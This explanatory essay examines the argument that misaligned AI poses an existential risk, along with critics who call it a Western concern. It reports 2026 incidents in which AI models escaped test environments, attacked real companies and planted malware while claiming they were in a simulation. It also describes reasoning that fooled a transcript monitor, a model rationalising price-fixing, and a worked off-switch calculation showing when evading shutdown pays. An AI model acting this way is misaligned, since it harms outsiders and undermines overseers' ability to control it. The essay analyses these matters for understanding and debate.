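# The "killer robots" story as an existential risk: what it claims and why critics call it a Western concern

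## What "killer robots", "existential risk" and "Western concern" mean

The killer-robots story is the claim that machines pursuing their own goals will escape human control and destroy humanity. Novelists and film-makers told versions of it for most of the twentieth century. In recent decades philosophers and computer scientists have argued for it seriously, and many of them class it as an existential risk, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Some critics think the prediction is false. Others object mainly to its prominence. They call it a preoccupation of rich Western countries and of the companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI), and they say it draws attention away from damage that AI already does.

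Both sides use "killer robot", "existential" and "Western" in more than one sense, which causes much of their disagreement.

### Three things called killer robots

The oldest meaning of "killer robot" is the rebellious machine of film, which has a humanlike body and face and usually resents people, like the one in *The Terminator*. Campaigners use the term for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action but serve the purposes of the people who deploy them. Headline writers also use it for software with misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what its makers or users intended, even though such software may have no body.

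AI researchers who tell the killer-robots story are worried about software. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute complains that newspapers illustrate the subject with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, so it is a party to the dispute, but that also makes it a good source on what its own side believes. It says the picture wrongly implies that a dangerous machine must be conscious, evil and a robot. A machine could do harm without malice, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam can flood an anthill without hating the ants. A misaligned system would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection", through which it might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders, or pay people who had no idea what they were working for.

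The killer-robot image remains in use, including among critics. A still of Arnold Schwarzenegger heads Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour's article about software makers' warnings.

An argument against one of the three often fails against the other two. For example, if no machine can be conscious or feel hatred, the film robot is impossible. But a heat-seeking missile hits the aircraft whether or not it feels anything, and misaligned software could do harm without hatred, as the people at the dam did.

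Another example is a rule that an officer must approve every strike. The Markup, an American news site, describes drones that need no human pilot and can use AI to identify targets. A drone of this kind applies criteria that an army gave it, in a war the army chose to fight. If it kills a farmer whom it has misidentified as a gunman, it has done the army's work badly. It has not rebelled, as The Markup's phrase about weapons that "make their own decisions about who to kill" suggests. The rule might prevent some of those deaths, and governments have discussed limits of this sort at the United Nations for years. But it would not affect a program that controls no weapon and was never meant to.

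The software already has a recent, small-scale example. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its datasets, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then admitted that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack. Seymour (2026) recounts in *The extinction pitch* that the models inferred that a Hugging Face server held the solutions to their tasks, got round the restrictions on their network access and broke in. Seymour argues that nothing went rogue, because the models did what OpenAI had instructed them to do. That seems only half right. OpenAI did want the tasks solved by hacking, but it had also restricted the models' network access and had not asked them to break into another company.

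Seymour's deeper objection is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. If he is right, the killer-robots story is seriously weakened, but autonomous weapons are as dangerous as before, because their goals belong to the soldiers. The Future of Life Institute answers this kind of objection with the example of a missile. It says a machine has a goal in the narrow sense if that is the simplest way to explain its behaviour. Seymour can accept this, but he denies that such a "goal" can act as a cause and give rise to further goals, such as self-preservation. The missile example doesn't answer him, because a missile has no further goals.

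### Existential risk and present harms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Philosophers disagree about the exact wording, but scale and permanence both matter. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. A world dictatorship might, even if it killed few people, if nobody could ever overthrow it.

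Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do: biased decisions about jobs or loans, wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, surveillance, and the exploited labour of the people who label data and screen violent material. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), adds the use of unready systems in war and health care, and blames it on exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and "AI war machines". So a killer robot in the campaigners' sense can appear on a list of present harms. A writer can dismiss killer robots as a fantasy when the term refers to software and still denounce them as weapons without contradiction.

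"Existential" also has more than one meaning. The headline of Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) applies the word to a failure of regulation. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI. She lists low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and the inhabitants of countries close to climate catastrophe, and says that "their existence is threatened". She is talking about particular people now alive. This is ordinary English, but it is a different claim from one about the whole species, and neither refutes the other. A harm that is not existential in the philosophers' sense may still be large.

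### From the weapons campaign to the autumn of 2026

"Killer robots" became a political slogan in April 2013, when a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was about autonomous weapons. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, named for AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, brought the argument about misaligned goals to a wide readership. The Future of Life Institute published two open letters in 2015. The January letter, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and the July letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* described the January letter as "remarkably even-handed" and criticised CNET and BBC News for their headlines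 about it. On 30 May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that said the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising legislation to pause AI development.

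The episode was hard to dismiss because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply and treats the figure as a personal estimate. The figure is good evidence of what a senior insider believes, but it is not a measurement of the risk.

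Critics responded within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about the industry's claims, defended Coxon against personal attacks but rejected the scenario. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already causing harm and that many of the risks are real, but argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Seymour used the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Saying that a product could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. Seymour believes Coxon's advance denial that the warning was a marketing stunt, but argues that sincere warnings can still be good for business, so the sincerity of Coxon and Hubinger does not rebut the criticism.

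### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, are behind much of this. AI safety is associated with catastrophic risk, and AI ethics with fairness, rights and power. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to Bostrom and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics.

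People in AI safety and AI ethics would diagnose the same fault differently. Suppose a program that sorts job applications keeps rejecting women. A safety researcher would suspect that its designers had specified the wrong objective. Someone from AI ethics would ask whose past hiring decisions the program had learned from, and who had decided to automate the sorting.

Many of the story's critics call themselves AI ethicists, while most of the people who applied the label "existential" came from philosophy and AI safety. The best-known critic is Timnit Gebru. According to Time, she co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost the job after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. Google maintains that she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk were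 overblown and that the real issue was "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two camps are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They sorted these by vocabulary into safety (2,874), ethics (2,959) and mixed (609). Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group, which Roytburg and Miller call a schism. But 51 percent of those authors counted as mixed, meaning their papers taken together used the vocabulary of both sides, which makes the gap look narrower. The study also doesn't cover newspapers, broadcasts and hearings, where much of the dispute about extinction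 takes place.

People from both communities spoke at a conference in Paris in February 2025, according to an article from the University of the Sunshine Coast. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned of extinction, and Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, who are prominent in AI ethics. Many people who argue about the killer-robots story, including Marcus and Seymour, belong to neither community. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) rejects the idea of two opposing sides.

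### Three readings of "Western concern"

Calling the killer-robots story a Western concern can mean that it arose in the West, that it reflects Western interests, or that mainly Westerners believe it. "The West" here loosely means Western Europe, North America and Australasia. The usual contrast is with the Global South, the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

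*Western by origin* is a historical claim, and historians of ideas and of fiction have the evidence to assess it. They would need to establish who told the story first and whether writers elsewhere came up with machine revolts independently. A Western origin is easy to show for the modern academic version, which came through the work of Bostrom, a Swede who worked at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, but harder to show for the older stories. In either case, the story's origin doesn't determine whether its prediction is true, just as germ theory is true outside Europe even though it was developed largely in European laboratories.

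*Western by stakes* is a claim about whose interests the story serves. Extinction would kill everyone, so the claim is about whose harms get priority. Whittaker argues, in a passage Belshaw reproduces, that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" amounts to treating other people's injuries as unimportant until then. Testing this claim means finding out who suffers the present harms, who receives the research money and regulators' attention, and who profits. It also helps to know what people outside the West debate about AI. In Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke describe a debate that ranges from hopes of leapfrogging, or skipping stages of development, to warnings of a new extraction economy. Both ends of that range are about who gains from the technology, which fits the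 claim about stakes, though one essay cannot show that extinction is missing from African debate.

*Western by belief* is a claim about how many people in which countries take the danger seriously. Where the idea began is a poor guide to this, because ideas travel. Englishmen wrote the rules of association football, but most of its followers live elsewhere. For *Could AI threaten humanity?*, published by the news site TechCabal, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether AI could become a threat "potentially even to the point of killing us all". Eight interviews can show that the question makes sense to people outside the West, but not how common any answer is. To find that out, pollsters would have to ask representative samples in many countries the same question, carefully translated. They would also have to ask separately whether people think extinction is possible and whether they worry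 about it, since someone may think it possible but have more pressing worries.

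## What the story claims, premise by premise

How many people believe the killer-robots story is a matter for pollsters. Whether it is true depends on an argument, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct step by step. They begin with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. People who give a powerful machine an objective may discover too late, as he did, that they left something out. Stripped down, the argument has five premises:

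1. AI systems will become more capable than people.
2. Some of these systems will have misaligned goals.
3. Almost any goal will give such a system reason to resist shutdown and gather resources.
4. It will be able to overpower the people who try to stop it.
5. Humanity will die out as a result.

A critic has to refute only one of the five premises to defeat the argument, though a defender can reply that other routes may lead to the same outcome. Many versions add an "intelligence explosion", Irving John Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to improve itself would do so repeatedly and soon far surpass people. An explosion would make the first and fourth premises easier to accept, but the argument doesn't require one. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the most detailed versions and puts much less weight on rapid self-improvement.

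### Goals nobody chose

In the researchers' version of the story, a machine only has to end up with a goal nobody meant it to have, which can happen in quite ordinary ways. It doesn't have to decide what to live for, as a person might choose a career, though the phrase "self-determined goals" suggests this.

Engineers often train a program by letting it act and rewarding it according to some measure of success, a method called reinforcement learning. If the measure is wrong, the program learns the wrong behavior. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a system that was meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick at the moment of release, so it learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall. In another case the measure was fine, but the program learned the wrong goal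 from it. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

A machine can also develop new goals while pursuing the one it has. A program told to book a flight has to find a way to pay for it, even though nobody listed payment as an objective. Payment is then an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. The usual examples are survival, resources, greater intelligence and protection of the final goal against tampering. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might pursue a stupid goal.

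None of this takes malice or consciousness, any more than flooding the anthill did. Carlsmith notes that a system might destroy people simply because they compete with it for resources or try to stop it. But the argument applies only to machines that plan. The systems that worry Carlsmith have three properties that Seymour's thermostat lacks. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, persuasion or hacking. They make plans using a model of the world, and that model accurately represents what power would do for them.

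### The off switch

Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish a task, which scores 10 points. There is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off first, in which case it scores 0. The machine can prevent this by disabling the switch, which subtracts 1 point. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.8 × 10 = 8, while disabling it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so a machine that picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch.

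The calculation includes neither fear of death nor the content of the task, so the 10 could stand for a cure for a disease or a pile of paper clips. But the result depends heavily on how much value the machine loses by disabling the switch. If it would lose 3, it would get only 7, so it leaves the switch alone. It disables the switch only if the loss is below 2, which is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of finishing.

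Designers can therefore try to make tampering less worthwhile, for example by watching the machine. Suppose overseers catch tampering half the time and switch the machine off when they do. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, which is less than leaving it alone is worth, so the machine doesn't tamper. But if the machine gets so good at hiding tampering that the chance of detection falls below 10 percent, it will disable the switch, even though its goal hasn't changed. This is one reason safety researchers distrust good behaviour in tests of weaker systems. Carlsmith expects that some misaligned systems might behave well long after their release because open defiance isn't yet worth the risk.

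Another way is to give the machine a second goal. If it valued obeying its operators at more than 2, it would leave the switch alone even with nobody watching. The example's result depends partly on the assumption that the machine has only one goal.

### More capable than people

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept superintelligence only for the sake of argument. They doubt that a set of tests can capture human intelligence, which takes many forms, and they point out that models at the time were easily fooled and sometimes failed at reasoning about causes.

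Carlsmith's version avoids much of this objection because it requires only a machine that is better than people at a few skills that bring power and can plan how to use them. By late 2026, it is hard to dispute that models can plan. They can pursue one objective for more than a day without human help, and during tests several have broken into the systems of real companies. No system yet exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

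In November 2025, El Louadi of the University of Tunis made a broader objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The argument runs from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and El Louadi held that nobody had observed any of the phenomena it requires. A year later, nobody has observed lethal misalignment, but misalignment that harms outsiders without killing them has now been documented.

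### Knowing what people value

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. The interview is among those Swoboda and colleagues collected. The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con artist may understand his victim's wishes perfectly without caring about them. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even after learning what people mean by "good". He concedes that this shows only what is possible in principle, and that in practice the ways people build intelligent machines might also tend to give them decent goals.

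Thorstad makes a better case than Mitchell's for that last possibility. He points out that most of the alarming examples involve simple systems or machines given goals as crude formulas. In one of the best known, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model far from the best available. It refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing interprets an instruction as including its ordinary, unstated limits.

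Thorstad also points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to worry about it. A catastrophe requires a machine that places almost no value on avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or one with another goal so strong that it outweighs everything else. According to Thorstad, no known failure comes close to that degree of misalignment.

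His conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because what a model says it would do may differ from what it does during a long task. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then took part in it during a business simulation and found reasons to justify it. His point about degrees still holds, because price-fixing is far less serious than mass murder. Defenders of the second premise have yet to show how training would produce a machine that is indifferent to human survival.

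### From useful power to catastrophic power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that machines have no drive to dominate. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he traced that drive to evolution, which shaped animals but not computers. This is a good objection to film robots, but it doesn't apply to the machine with the off switch. That machine has no drive to dominate either, and it disables the switch because doing so better achieves its goal.

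The harder problem for the third premise is that an agent can find power useful without trying to seize all of it. Thorstad separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power. The story depends on a third, that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people, fairness and the rule of law. Few people who want some power want to rule the world. He notes that many writers make only the first claim when they state the idea, then assume or argue that the second follows. He examines leading arguments for the third and finds that none establishes it.

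Some researchers have tried to close the gap with proofs. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built formal models in which agents with even harmless goals acquired resources, with possibly harmful side effects. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021. They define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. They show that positions with more options have more power for most ways of assigning the rewards.

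For example, suppose a machine can end up either "off" or in one of two states that it can reach only by staying on. Three different rewards are assigned at random, one to each state. The largest lands on "off" one time in three, so a machine that seeks the largest reward will avoid shutdown two times in three. If staying on leads to 99 possible states instead of two, it will avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

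Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the machine only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most machines will tend to enter it. If that is true, engineers have an easy solution to the problem. If it is false because a sensible machine would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states also tells us little about how the machine would treat "off". I think his last objection is the most damaging.

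Turner and colleagues' result covers most ways of shuffling a machine's goals, but a machine acts on the goals it has, and nobody picks those by shuffling. The result can therefore predict a machine's behavior only if training works like a shuffle, which Turner and colleagues don't show.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He drops the special assumptions about rewards and considers any agent that maximises expected value, with final goals drawn at random and no outcome favoured in advance. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but also finds that often nobody can tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. Control of a laboratory, for example, helps with different goals than control of a newspaper. This limit matters less when absolute or nearly absolute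 power is within reach, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it prefers. The third premise is therefore most convincing for a machine that could gain that much power, and is much less useful for predicting how the systems of 2026 will behave.

### What the models did in 2026

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described similar cases involving its Claude models. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents and four models. Each model's task was to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models attacked real systems in runs lasting about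 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic identified two faults: recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Claude Mythos 5, the worst case, planted malicious software in a public repository and then entered a security company's database, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Researchers re-ran the model from various points with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. It became more likely to mention possible harm, but it hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

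This is close to the calculation at the off switch. Harm to outsiders should have weighed heavily in the model's decision, but the model discounted it by reasoning that the outsiders weren't real. The incident also bears on Seymour's claim that a language model's "goal" cannot give rise to further goals, because the model pursued one objective through several others, whether or not it wanted anything. To publish the software, it needed an account, which required an email address, and it looked for money to get one.

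The evidence for the rest of the story is much thinner. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. None of the four incidents centred on a model resisting shutdown. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried and failed to abort its task before it broke into outside systems. Another model stopped once it realised that its target was real, although it carried on in most re-runs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in deployment, but several of these models misjudged something very similar.

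Training also seems to help. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The real improvement may be smaller, because the newer models' output correctly described the scenario as simulated every time. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it has given METR, an outside evaluator, access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the assessment doesn't cover, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

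The incidents support a mild form of the second premise and show models pursuing instrumental goals on a small scale. They provide no evidence that a model seeks power for any larger purpose or could keep it against serious resistance.

### Could people stop it?

The psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the idea of an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer by saying "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine trying to exterminate them and turn it off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

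Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for energy, chips, cables and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably know this and try to keep people alive, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, and robotics lags far behind software. People could stop and reconsider at each step towards such an economy, and before giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

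Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after the arrival of superintelligence. They have little faith in the later ones, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks and hide copies of itself without anyone giving it resources or access. This argument is persuasive for a machine that outclasses people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning, but it depends heavily on defining superintelligence that way. A system with superhuman hacking skills but no way to run a power station would still face the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe. Their point about dependence is also limited, because it gives a machine a reason to wait but not to give up its goal.

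Swoboda and colleagues think the earlier checkpoints are better, provided that people can recognise a dangerous system before they finish building it and can agree to stop. They doubt that people can do either. New abilities have often surprised developers, and when the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for that institute, but the laboratories' response is a matter of record.

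The incidents of 2026 are a modest test of whether people notice. One of the four took place in January, but Anthropic identified it only in August, after its first search missed it. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made the activity look harmless. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, and about half once researchers removed the reasoning. But the newer monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour, and the malicious software was gone from the repository in less than an hour.

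Swoboda and colleagues call a related argument the argument from human frailty. Its proponents hold that AI is dangerous only in combination with carelessness, greed or belief in hype, so fixing those failings would deal with the danger, and nobody needs to spend much on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this advice is empty if every accident counts as frailty, and that if only certain failings matter, someone has to study the takeover scenarios to find out which.

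Anthropic's account supports this. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended, which is a human failure. It also describes a second failure, in the models, that can be traced partly to human decisions. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. The choice between the versions was a checkpoint, and a company that takes the danger seriously made it with imperfect information.

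Carlsmith doesn't think failure at the checkpoints is inevitable. He expects smaller disasters to come first and thinks they could lead to recalls, laws and international agreements. Countries have held back from human cloning, and accidents slowed the spread of nuclear power. He worries most about rapid progress, which would leave little time to learn, and about competition, which would put any company that paid for safety at a disadvantage if its rivals did not.

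### From defeat to extinction

The last premise gets less attention than the others, and Carlsmith's argument does not include it. His argument ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power to machines, which he considers very likely to be an existential catastrophe whether or not people survive. Swoboda and colleagues treat his scenario as one of extinction, but his six premises don't require that.

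Richards and colleagues object that superior intelligence isn't what usually wipes out a species. They cite the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off many animals more intelligent than any plant. They argue that one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that current AI does none of these. But the plant example also supports the story, because the plants had no hostile intentions, and Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system might destroy people through indifference to their food, water and air. He also thinks engineers might remove a system's readiness to harm people directly while leaving it misaligned in other respects. Such a system might take control mostly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services, and leave billions of people alive with no say in their future.

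### Six numbers multiplied

Carlsmith put a probability on each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The last column of the table shows what the product would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure (2021) | Product if this premise were certain |
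|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% |
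| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent, so halving any one of them halves the result. A critic who gives the third premise a 4 percent chance instead of 40 gets about half a percent. Carlsmith found that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

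The method has known problems. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the product down. But Carlsmith reworked the argument with three premises instead of six and still got about 5 percent, although he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six. The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. His estimate could also be too high, since he worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on these risks, and he says that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.

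By late 2026 companies are building and selling systems that plan and act for hours, so the second premise looks nearly settled and the first is much closer to being met than it was in 2021. Setting both to 100 percent and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of just under 10 percent. But those other figures may change too, because faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe, while the improvement in Anthropic's newer models suggests that training can reduce some kinds of misalignment. Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the third and fifth premises, and the incidents of 2026 provide more evidence about the third.

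## How the story came to be classed as an existential risk

Carlsmith gave his highest probability, 95 percent, to the last of his six premises, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Nobody could test that premise by observing machines, because it depends mostly on what "existential catastrophe" means. Bostrom had defined existential risk only nineteen years earlier.

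### From a philosopher's definition to a public statement

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft affects one person, who can recover from it, while a genocide is terminal for its victims but local. He called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

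Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, humanity dies out suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop much further. In a shriek, civilisation advances, but only into a narrow and undesirable version of what it could have been. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses everything worth having. His list included the killer-robots story from the start, as a bang. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes his warning that people might build a superintelligence and "give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind".

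Bostrom's 2013 definition still refers to intelligent life from Earth, not humanity. Read literally, it might not cover a case in which machines killed everyone and went on to build something admirable. Kasirzadeh prefers to speak of humanity, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord did in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at about 1 in 10, well above his figures for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives these as probabilities of extinction, a common mistake, since Ord also counted futures in which people survive but humanity loses its long-term potential.

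The statement of 30 May 2023 used the word "extinction" instead of the philosophers' vocabulary. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a one-sentence statement, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the singer Grimes. A few came from outside the West, among them Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal.

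The sentence doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. One signatory might have been thinking of a machine with misaligned goals and another of a terrorist using AI to design a virus. The signatures are therefore good evidence that prominent people feared extinction from AI, but weaker evidence that they believed the killer-robots story. The wording still spread quickly. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament, according to *AI going rogue?*, a critical review of research on the subject (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

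### What the label adds

People who call a danger existential usually claim that it deserves priority, because even a small chance of such a large loss matters. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000, which is more than malaria kills in a year. Few sceptics would put the chance much lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000.

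The total becomes far larger if it includes people who would otherwise have been born. If humanity could last another million years, with 8 billion births a century, extinction would prevent 80 trillion lives, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would equal an expected loss of 8 billion. In 2013, Bostrom assumed that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

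Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists has lost anything. The central idea of longtermism is to give great weight to future generations, and critics often attack the existential-risk label by attacking longtermism. Most longtermists say that each life counts equally and that future people are more numerous, but Bareis and colleagues describe longtermism as the view that the lives of possible future people are worth more than those of people now alive. The case for priority doesn't depend on counting future people, because at Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent, the expected loss among people now alive would be 400 million lives.

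A bigger gap in the argument is that priorities depend on how much anyone can reduce a danger, as well as on how many deaths to expect from it. If a billion dollars could cut the 1 in 10,000 chance by 1 percent of its value, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Charity evaluators put the cost of saving a life from malaria at several thousand dollars, so the same money spent on malaria could save well over 100,000 people. Supporters of the label can reply that the chance is much higher than 1 in 10,000, or that safety research is still so cheap and neglected that a little money would achieve a lot. Both replies are reasonable, but neither follows from the size of the loss.

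### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price makes a more modest case for attention that doesn't appeal to future generations. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had called for less talk of doomsday, and he complained that its writers seemed unaware of this principle.

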